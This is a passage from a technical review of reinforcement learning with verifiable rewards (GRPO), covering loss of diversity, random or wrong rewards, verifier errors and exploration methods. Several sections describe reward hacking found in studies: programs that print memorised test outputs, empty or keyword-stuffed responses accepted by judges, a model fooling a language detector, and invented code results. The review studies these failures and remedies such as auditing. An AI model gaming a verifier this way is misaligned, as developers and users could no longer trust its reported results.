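The harm occurs on problems that need the rarer method. The quadratic formula alone cannot solve a cubic equation, but factoring sometimes can. If the model tries factoring in 10% of its attempts at such a cubic, and factoring always works there, it has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If training on quadratics has reduced the rate of factoring to 1%, the chance is 15%. At that rate, 256 attempts would still give a 92% chance, so repeated sampling can recover a method that has become rare, but it takes many more attempts.

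Later training also becomes harder. If the model now tries factoring only once in 1,000 attempts, a new run on cubic equations would start with almost no reward signal, even though the original model would have learned from them easily.

Diversity also matters when the task calls for many good answers, such as proposing candidate molecules for a drug. For these tasks, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose each correct rollout has a reward of 1, and three rollouts in ten reach one good outcome while one reaches another. The three then receive about 3.3 each and the one receives 10, so both outcomes have the same total reward. In a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one, while the modified version found all four. Applying this to the quadratic equation would require a way to recognise which method each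 rollout used, because both methods produce the same final answer.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that losing diversity can eventually destroy accuracy. When they trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO and several variants, including one with a KL penalty, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They prove, under assumptions about step size and response length, that GRPO and two of its variants come to rely on a single strategy for each problem, and argue that good accuracy requires more than one. Their remedy prompts the model to try several strategies on each problem and keeps any one of them from dominating the updates. It improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

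The improvement does not prove that lost diversity caused the collapse, because the remedy also changes the prompts and the size of the updates. Suk and Duan showed that overly large updates can cause a collapse by themselves. A model can also use only one method on each problem but many methods across problems. In Chen, Li and Zou's theory, relying on the single most reliable pattern gives the highest possible accuracy.

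## What does the model learn when the reward is random or wrong?

Random rewards contain no information about which response is better, so training with them is a useful control experiment. Any consistent change must come from the algorithm or the base model.

### Two equally good arms

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested learning algorithms on a bandit with two arms that pay the same on average. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, favoured neither arm, while GRPO drifted towards the arm it was more likely to choose at the start.

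They attribute this to the shortcuts that GRPO adds to the plain gradient, such as clipping and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If both arms draw rewards from the same distribution, the division cannot cause the drift by itself, because each arm's advantages still average zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that clipping can cause it.

Random rewards push a response's probability up as often as down, so on average the pushes cancel. Clipping can upset this balance when the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch of rollouts. The usual limit is 20% of the response's starting probability. A response that starts at 10% can reach 12% or 8%, so clipping can block pushes in both directions. A response that starts at 90% can fall to 72% but cannot rise to 108%, so clipping can block only its downward pushes, and this favours responses that were already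 likely.

Oertell and colleagues also gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Accuracy stayed about the same with two algorithms that follow the true gradient more closely than GRPO does. With GRPO, accuracy changed a lot, rising with one random seed and falling with another, so we can conclude little from a single run with random rewards.

### The models that improved

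Shao and colleagues had already found large gains when they trained the same model with GRPO on ordinary mathematics problems but changed what earned a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
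| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the marked box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly changed little or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. No substitute for correct rewards raised its score there by more than 4.5 points.

A habit that the model already had explains part of the gain. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, or half the gain.

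Much of this benefit did not require training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### Why did random rewards help?

Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping amplified the coding habit. When they removed clipping, accuracy no longer rose reliably, although some runs still improved by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), runs with the same model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

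Chen and colleagues also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This does not rule out clipping as a cause of the gains, because under random rewards the unclipped part is noise. Accumulated noise grows as the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise at each step would match it after about 17², or 289, steps. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence that something else can produce the gains.

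Increased confidence alone does not explain why training with random rewards can improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards made the model's outputs less varied with clipping and more varied without it, and that accuracy could rise in both cases. On a harder training set, the outputs became less varied but accuracy did not improve.

They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of G rollouts are correct, correct rewards give those n a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. With random rewards, the expected loss of advantage is the same amount, which is 3 when 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and 4 when 8 are. But this loss cancels the original advantage, so correct responses get no push on average. The calculation may explain why stronger models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

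The model may also have memorised the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded.

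Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems too. They took two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from the end of main pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. They trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average with one set of rollouts and 13.7 with another, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. Rollout quality cannot explain this difference, because both versions learned from the same rollouts.

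In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Since the training prompts contained no problems, the model probably learned to follow the instruction more reliably, not to do new mathematics. The best run overstates the typical effect, and picking it out requires knowing the correct answers.

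Finally, the base models' reported starting scores may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could substantially raise the Qwen model's starting accuracy. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that several well-known gains from RLVR shrank or disappeared when the base and trained models were given the same prompts, number of attempts and version of the test.

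The finding that random rewards can raise benchmark scores has held up, but the effect depends heavily on the model, the test and the random seed. The cause remains disputed. In 2025 Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open, but in their 2026 revision they attribute the gains to clipping and say that such gains need not reflect real improvements in ability. Memorisation and better use of behaviours the model already had probably account for much of the Qwen result. A study that reports a gain from RLVR on one Qwen model therefore needs a run with random rewards for comparison, and preferably a second family of models.

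### When the verifier makes random mistakes

Real verifiers are wrong only some of the time. A false negative rejects a correct response, for example because it contains "1/2" where the answer key has "0.5". A false positive accepts an incorrect one, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests. Youden's index J combines the two error rates:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

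The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. If errors are random, the chance that a rollout earns a reward is

q = false-positive rate + J × p

where p is the success probability. Raising the reward therefore raises p if J is positive and lowers it if J is negative.

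Suppose p = 0.05 and both error rates are 10%. In 1,000 rollouts, the verifier accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 incorrect ones, so only about a third of the rewarded rollouts are correct. But J = 0.8, and the average update is still in the right direction. Correct rollouts are rewarded 90% of the time and incorrect ones 10%, so in a large group their average GRPO advantages are +2.19 and −0.12.

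Rad and colleagues included these errors in the equation behind their natural-selection model of GRPO. With one correct and one incorrect mode, it becomes

dp/dt = η J [p(1 − p)]² / √(q(1 − q))

The success rate rises towards 1 when J is positive, stays where it is when J is zero and falls towards 0 when J is negative. According to Rad and colleagues, noise that leaves J positive changes only how fast the success rate rises.

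They estimate that halving J roughly doubles the training time. But the denominator also depends on the error rates, so the delay can be much longer on hard problems. These are the speeds that the equation gives compared with a perfect verifier, all with J = 0.8:

| False negatives | False positives | Speed at p = 0.05 | Speed at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 89% | 89% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 8% |
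| 0% | 20% | 41% | 6% |

False positives do more harm because almost all responses to a hard problem are wrong, so even a low error rate produces many undeserved rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation of these noisy rewards then shrinks the signal from the few real successes.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped some of the verifier's results at random. As predicted, accuracy on unseen problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But even when J was positive, noise lowered the accuracy reached in a fixed amount of training. Gupta and Joshi report that runs with J = 0.3 reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

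A penalty for drifting from the base model can make this loss permanent, however long training runs. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the base model's odds of success by exp(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β = 0.2 and p starts at 0.05, the best policy succeeds 89% of the time with a perfect verifier (J = 1) but only 19% of the time with J = 0.3.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though 40% of the training questions had their rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

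### When one wrong method always passes

J averages over all wrong responses, so it does not distinguish random errors from errors concentrated in one method. Suppose again that p = 0.05 and both error rates are 10%, but every false positive comes from one shortcut, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The model uses this shortcut in 9.5% of its rollouts and it always passes, but J is still 0.8.

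The plain policy gradient raises the correct method's score at a rate of 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.14) = 0.038 and the shortcut's score at 0.095 × (1 − 0.14) = 0.082. Both become more common at first because they replace responses that always fail. But the shortcut gains faster, and if training continues long enough, it displaces the correct method. By then almost every wrong response passes, so the false-positive rate is close to 1 and J has fallen to about −0.1.

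This is reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing the intended task. A model can learn to do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces a shortcut sampled by chance like any other success. Training can't reinforce a shortcut the model never samples, so rare shortcuts, like rare solutions, are less likely to be learned. If a model tries a shortcut once in 100,000 rollouts on average, a run with 10,000 rollouts has about a 10% chance of sampling it.

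Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged answers to MATH problems and the outcome depended partly on chance. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. With another judge, 94% of outputs eventually consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Rewarding short Python programs with incomplete tests did much less harm. The tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on unseen problems barely changed and the false positives did not spread over 800 steps.

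The usual checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which is safer than accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi found that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7 to 14% of correct answers on average. On MATH-500, one language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its J is about 0.5, which would be good enough if the errors were random, but models can learn to trigger many of the errors such judges make.

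### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared different errors under controlled conditions. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a perfect verifier, success rates rose from about 20% to 90%. They then introduced one kind of error at a time:

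| Verifier error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, because the model first had to drop the format |
| Rejects every answer in English | A longer delay, after which Qwen answered in Chinese and OLMo found a way to fool the language detector |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Accuracy levelled off early |
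| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

The two keywords had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Responses with "Certainly" still worked through the arithmetic, while responses with "python" contained code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier.

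To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a keyword's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing it. Suppose 20% of all responses are correct, so the standard deviation of the reward is 0.4. If responses containing a keyword are correct 30% of the time, the keyword's conditional advantage is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = +0.25. If they are correct 5% of the time, it is −0.375.

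Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Rewarding a common phrase caused a collapse when the phrase's conditional advantage was negative, and usually made accuracy level off when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm.

This also explains why rewarding the same keyword can help one model and ruin another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate when Shao and colleagues rewarded it for any response containing "python". Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 49.4% for all its answers, so the conditional advantage was about +0.23.

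The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the model's final accuracy. In one comparison, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to lower final accuracy, probably because it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

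Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it for one step in ten mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off early, but preventing a collapse required using it every other step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the keyword, but they combined it with correct arithmetic.

### What the verifier cannot reveal

The model may be getting worse even as the reward rises. Suppose the share of responses that are accepted rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%. Responses that are both accepted and correct then fall from 40% to 36% of the total.

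*Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives when the wrong share grows, for a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely, and let h be the wrong share of accepted responses. Under the plain policy gradient with very small steps, h grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h |s_H − s_G|² > 0

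The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour wrongly accepted responses even more. For example, learning to write code that runs without errors could favour programs that print memorised outputs over programs that solve the problem. The second term is never negative, and it grows with h if the directions stay the same, so reward hacking can reinforce itself.

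The paper also proves that the verifier's results alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose the verifier accepts programs A and B, but only one of them is correct. The training record is the same either way, so any method that relies only on the record must treat both cases the same. No such method is guaranteed to detect wrongly accepted responses, identify them, or make them less common without the risk of making correct ones less common too. Recording more rollouts or limiting how far the model drifts does not change this.

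These worst-case results assume no other knowledge about what makes a response correct. A programmer who reads program A and sees that it only prints memorised outputs can use that knowledge to tell the two cases apart.

The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses by checking whether they are really correct, and to use the results to adjust the training updates. The adjustment must be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's false positives. In experiments with bandits and a language model, auditing only some responses was enough to make wrongly accepted responses less common and correct ones more common.

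Audits are least likely to find a shortcut while it is still rare. If 1% of accepted responses use it, a random audit of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If 10% use it, the same audit will almost certainly find it, but by then training has made the shortcut ten times as common.

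## Can deliberate exploration reach solutions that ordinary sampling misses?

RLVR can reinforce a response only after the model has sampled it, and GRPO does nothing to make the model sample unlikely responses. A standard remedy in bandit theory is to give a bonus to arms that the learner has rarely tried.

### A bonus for rarely tried arms

The best-known version is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed in 2002. At round t, the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

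μ̂_i + √(2 log t / n_i)

where μ̂_i is the arm's average reward so far and n_i is the number of times the learner has pulled it. The bonus shrinks each time the learner pulls the arm and slowly grows while the learner pulls others, so the learner always comes back to a neglected arm eventually.

In the earlier problem, a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and a better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. When the better arm failed on its first pull, the fast-cooling softmax learner often never tried it again. After the same failure, a UCB learner pulls the safe arm in rounds three and four. By round five, the safe arm's score is 0.5 + 1.04 = 1.54 and the better arm's is 0 + 1.79 = 1.79, so the learner tries the better arm again.

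The rule does not work directly on a language model's responses. Almost every long response is unique, so its count is either zero or one, which gives the learner almost no information. To make the counts useful, the designer has to decide which responses to treat as similar.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) proves that grouping similar responses is not enough by itself to reduce worst-case regret in a bandit where K responses lead to only m different answers. If the learner cannot predict which answer an untried response leads to, its worst-case regret over T pulls still grows like the smaller of T and K. If trying one response reveals all the others with the same answer, regret falls to the order of √(mT log T), as if there were only m arms. In an intermediate case, each new answer lets the learner rule out a fraction ρ of the responses that lead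 to it. This adds a term (1 − ρ)/p to the bound, where p is the share of all responses that lead to the best answer. With p = 0.0001, the term is 10,000 if ρ = 0 and 1,000 if ρ = 0.9. Exploration therefore helps most when the model generalises well from one failed response to others like it.

### Counting final answers

In their experiments, Song and colleagues treat responses with the same final answer as the same arm. This is practical because the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even with many samples.

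They first used the counts to study ordinary training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, and drew the same number of rollouts from each untrained base model. The models in training solved new problems faster at first, but the untrained models eventually solved more of the training problems. Training also reduced the number of different answers, even on problems that the model had not yet solved.

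This is surprising, because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every rollout fails. If training on one problem didn't affect answers to others, the model would keep answering its unsolved problems as the base model does. The loss of variety probably spreads from solved problems through the shared parameters. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because the trained and untrained models left different sets of problems unsolved.

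To counteract this, Song and colleagues add a bonus to the training objective. For an answer a to problem x, it is proportional to

min(1, √(1/N(x, a)))

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem during the run. A model could earn this bonus by writing an unusual number after the same old reasoning, so the update leaves out the tokens of the final answer.

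The bonus helped the models solve more training problems, but it did not reliably improve test accuracy. UCB returns to a disappointing arm because its low rewards may have been bad luck. But a verifier always scores the same answer the same way, so one check is enough to rule out a wrong answer. A better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, a new answer gets +0.5, one the model has given four times gets 0, and one it has given 100 times gets −0.4.

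These penalties can also help the model reach answers it has never given. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.1%, the wrong answers the model has already given have a combined probability of 90%, and other wrong answers make up the rest. If the penalties halve the weight of the wrong answers already given, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.18%. If they removed those answers, it would rise to 1%.

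Song and colleagues also tested a bonus based only on the current group, not the history of the run. It penalises each rollout in proportion to the number of other rollouts with the same answer. In the prime-number example, two rollouts gave 77, four gave 78 and two gave 58, so the penalty is 1/8 for each rollout that gave 77 or 58 and 3/8 for each that gave 78.

A model could exploit the whole-run bonus by filling a group with eight copies of its rarest answer, or the within-group bonus by repeating the same eight wrong answers on every visit to a problem. In practice, the whole-run bonus led to more solved training problems. The within-group bonus led to more variety, with 5.4 different answers per group of eight on unsolved problems, compared with 4.9 for the whole-run bonus and 4.8 for GRPO. Both bonuses beat GRPO on most tests with up to 32 attempts, and by the end of training the within-group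 bonus did better when the model had many attempts.

Counting answers cannot distinguish solving an equation with the quadratic formula from solving it by factoring, because both give the same answer. It also helps little with programs and written proofs, where nearly every answer is different.

### Novelty in the model's internal features

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare responses by the activity they produce inside the model. They average the activations of the last layer over all the tokens in a response and compress the result into a feature vector h of 512 numbers. During training, each rollout gets a bonus proportional to

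hᵀ M⁻¹ h, with M = λI + Σ h_j h_jᵀ

where the sum runs over the rollouts in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. Suppose λ = 1, seven rollouts have the features (1, 0) and the eighth has (0, 1). M then has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, so each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2. The formula works like a count in which similar responses add to each other's totals. It starts afresh with every batch, so it has no memory of what the model tried earlier in the run.

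The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way. On AIME 2024, its pass@80 matched the pass@256 of the same model trained with GRPO, so it needed about a third as many attempts. To match GRPO's pass@256, it needed about a sixth as many attempts on MATH and about a thirteenth as many on GSM8K. With many attempts, GRPO did worse than the base model, while the new method did as well as the base model or better. AIME 2024 is a small test set, but the new method also had an advantage on the two larger ones.

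Tuyls and colleagues think the method may do more than sharpen what the base model already does. They sampled one response to each MATH problem from each model and measured how likely each response was under the base model. Responses from their model tended to be less likely than the base model's own, while responses from the GRPO model tended to be more likely. This does not show that their model found new ways to solve problems correctly, because the comparison included wrong responses as well as right ones, and we would expect a bonus for unusual features to produce unusual text.

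The same measure can choose among responses without training. The model generates a large pool of responses, and the algorithm repeatedly picks the one least like those already picked and sends it to the verifier. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this roughly halved the number of checks needed to find a correct response on four test sets. The method didn't help the weakest models and sometimes made their results worse. It did worse than random selection when the model sampled at a high temperature, probably because incoherent text looks novel.

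*XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure of novelty, the probability of the response itself. If a correct rollout has a lower average log-probability per token than the rest of its group, its advantage rises by up to half. Wrong rollouts get no bonus, which avoids rewarding nonsense but also means the bonus cannot help when every rollout is wrong.

### Changing the model that does the sampling

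Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common but never changes how tokens rank by probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes them 75% and 25%. Adding a little random noise to the model's parameters can make the second token more likely than the first, and the same noise affects every token of the response.

Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, tested deliberate exploration on two 7-billion-parameter models. Their best method divides each group of 16 rollouts among four slightly different copies of the model and learns during training how much noise to add to each parameter. With the same number of rollouts as GRPO, it raised average accuracy over six mathematics test sets from 43.0% to 44.0% for OLMo and from 45.4% to 46.9% for Qwen. The OLMo gain is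 only about one and a half times its standard error, although the new method also did better in a check with three random seeds.

They also checked whether the noise produced more useful groups by comparing the rollouts for each training problem with those from a GRPO run. Problems where only their method found a correct response outnumbered those where only GRPO did. Raising the temperature had the opposite effect and produced more responses with no readable answer. However, the method is very sensitive to the amount of noise, and OLMo's accuracy fell to zero when the noise variance was about ten times higher.

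*EEPO* (2025) steers the model away from what it has just sampled. The model writes half of a group's rollouts, and the algorithm then takes one gradient step on a temporary copy of the model to make those rollouts less likely. This step penalizes high-probability tokens most. The copy writes the other half, and the algorithm trains the original model on the full group as usual. It uses the temporary copy only when the model's outputs have become too predictable.

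Unlike many exploration methods, this one has a direct comparison with drawing more rollouts:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with more rollouts | *EEPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0% | 23.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.6% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 35.1% | 38.3% |

These accuracies are averages over four or five mathematics test sets, and much of the improvement comes from small ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, about two thirds of the advantage over extra rollouts comes from AMC 2023, where the gain is three problems out of 40.

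### Problems that the base model never solved

None of these results shows what happens on problems that the base model almost always fails. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected such problems for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. The model had failed all 128 attempts at each problem, even with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.

They first tried three common ways to encourage exploration:

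- A bonus for entropy, the randomness of the model's next token, solved about as few problems as ordinary training. The randomness soon grew out of control.
- A looser clipping limit, which lets rare successes have a larger effect, also increased randomness without solving noticeably more problems.
- Rewarding pass@k instead of single attempts did worse than ordinary training, and larger values of k made it worse still.

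Qu and colleagues attribute the second failure to the large change needed to learn from a rare success. A single gradient step makes the model less confident in its usual tokens but is too small to teach it the new response. Pass@k training fails because it encourages variety by giving some credit to wrong rollouts, which weakens the contrast with the few correct ones.

Adding easy problems also made things worse. The model quickly improved on them and then stalled on the hard ones. In a test with one hard problem and one easy one, the easy problem helped slightly if it was closely related to the hard one, but greatly slowed learning if it was unrelated. This fits Prakash and Buvanesh's finding that easier problems help only if they require the right skill. In the larger experiments, some of the harm may also have come from giving hard problems a smaller share of training.

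Giving the model the start of a human-written solution worked better. For each problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening from which the base model could reach the right answer at least once. They then trained on an equal mix of the original problems and versions that included the opening and an instruction to continue from it. The model trains only on its own continuations and is not trained to imitate the human text. The results below are for problems given without an opening. HMMT is a mathematics competition whose problems were not used in training.

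| Training | pass@1, hard problems | pass@16, hard problems | pass@16, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 63.8% |
| GRPO, hard and easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 62.8% |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5% | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 48.1% |
| Imitating openings and the model's own correct continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 50.9% |

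Ordinary GRPO surprisingly accounts for most of the rise in pass@1, even though the base model had failed every problem 128 times. When tested again, the base model solved 7.4% of the problems within 16 attempts (first row), which helps explain GRPO's result because it shows that some problems were difficult but not impossible. POPE's clearest advantage is in pass@16, where it added nearly 10 points to GRPO's result. It helped more when training also included about 1,000 easy problems, raising pass@1 on the hard problems from 2.2% to 14.0%.

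Imitation probably failed because human solutions are written very differently from the model's own reasoning. Models trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning did not solve noticeably more hard problems than models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

### Does the skill remain without the help?

A model can learn to finish a solution without learning how to start it. Suppose a problem depends on an idea that the model has once in 10,000 attempts, and it then completes the solution half the time, for a success rate of 0.005%. If the prompt contains the idea, the success rate is 50% and almost every group of attempts gives a training signal. But if this training only makes the model perfect at finishing, its success rate without the hint rises to just 0.01%, because it still has the idea only once in 10,000 attempts.

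Qu and colleagues argue that this happens because the model, while working from an opening, often restates and rederives parts of it, so training reinforces those steps along with the rest. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the opening. This version solved more problems with the opening but did worse without it, as their explanation predicts.

Another approach is to put worked examples in the prompt. When every initial rollout on a problem fails, Bamba and colleagues look for similar problems that the model has already solved during training, add two of those solutions to the prompt, and sample again. In one test, this produced correct answers to 15 to 20% of previously unsolved problems, though ordinary retries would also have solved some of them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 16 more attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one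 correct answer.

All the final tests used prompts without examples, so any improvement had to persist without them. On three competition test sets, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an average pass@1 of 35.1%, compared with 33.2% for the best rival method. The full method also includes the novelty bonus and a UCB-like rule for allocating rollouts among problems. When Bamba and colleagues removed only the worked examples from the method, accuracy by majority vote over 32 attempts fell by 4.2%, so the examples seem to add to what the other components contribute. Even randomly chosen examples helped, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from showing the model what a complete solution looks like.

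A designer can also rewrite the problem in an easier form. If the designer turns an open question into one with four choices, a model guessing at random would produce both right and wrong answers in about 90% of groups of eight. But most of the resulting training signal would be noise, because training would reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. A smaller version of the same task avoids this, and in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment, the skill carried over to the full-sized problems without help.

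These methods differ in where their information comes from. Bonuses, parameter noise and suppression all rely on the model's own samples and the verifier. Worked examples from the model's earlier successes do too, except that a separate model finds the similar problems. A human-written opening adds information from outside, possibly an idea the model would almost never have produced. POPE's success therefore shows that a model can learn such an idea through reinforcement learning, but not that it could have discovered the idea by itself. Its pass@16 results also don't show whether the base model would have found the same solutions in several thousand attempts.

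### What exploration costs

Each method has to be better than spending the same resources on more rollouts, and few of the experiments test this directly.

| Method | What it adds to GRPO | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answer counts (Song and colleagues) | A record of answers, and tasks with few possible answers | GRPO with the same number of rollouts |
| Internal features (Tuyls and colleagues) | Feature vectors and a matrix calculation for each group | GRPO, by the number of attempts needed at test time |
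| Parameter noise (Venkatkrishna and colleagues) | A different optimiser and about 1.5 times the training time | GRPO with the same number of rollouts |
| Suppression (*EEPO*) | One extra gradient step, with little effect on training time | GRPO with the same number of rollouts, and with more |
| Solution openings (Qu and colleagues) | A written solution to every hard problem, and a search for a useful opening | GRPO on the same problems |
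| Worked examples (Bamba and colleagues) | A store of solved problems and, for the full method, 4.7% more time per step | Other training algorithms |

The extra time for parameter noise comes mostly from software designed to run one version of the model at a time, so better software could reduce it. Until then, a fair comparison would give GRPO the same extra time. If training time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts, GRPO could use groups of 24 instead of 16. At p = 0.01, this would raise the chance of at least one success from 15% to 21%.

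Choosing responses by their internal features at test time reduces calls to the verifier but not computation, because the model still has to write the whole pool. If a computer can check an answer with very little computation, checking every response is simpler. Selection is worthwhile when each check is expensive, for example because a human expert has to read the response.

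## What does theory say about going beyond the base model?

The claim that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its base model can mean three things. The narrowest is that training can never reinforce a response whose probability is exactly zero, because the model never samples it. This is true but rarely matters, because the softmax that turns a language model's scores into probabilities gives every token, and therefore every response, some probability. Exact zeros come mainly from sampling settings, such as restricting each choice to the 50 most likely tokens.

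A stronger claim is that some responses are too unlikely to find in practice. If p = 10^−12, a billion rollouts on the problem have only a 0.1% chance of containing a success. The practical limit is the model's effective support, the responses it produces often enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore judge whether a model has access to a solution at a stated sampling budget. Most of the theory concerns this second claim.

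The third claim is that training cannot help with a problem the model never solves during the run. This does not follow from the first two. Suppose a model solves problem A with probability 0.1 and problem B with probability 10^−6, and both depend on the same skill. If practice on A raises the log-odds of success on both by 10, the probability rises to 0.9996 on A and to 0.022 on B, even if the model never solved B during training.

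### How rare is too rare?

To measure how well a base model covers the responses it needs, Foster and colleagues use the coverage coefficient

C = max π\*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

where the maximum runs over all prompts x and responses y. Here π\* is the policy with the highest reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the base model. If C is 1,000, some response is 1,000 times as likely under the best policy as under the base model.

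For a single prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, the formula becomes

C = e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β))

With a weak penalty, C is close to 1/p, the average number of attempts needed for one success. For example, at p = 10^−6 and β = 0.05, C is about 998,000 and the best policy succeeds 99.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, C is only about 21,600, but the best policy succeeds 2.2% of the time. A low C therefore doesn't always mean that the base model is good at finding the rare response, because C can also be low when the penalty keeps the best policy from producing that response often.

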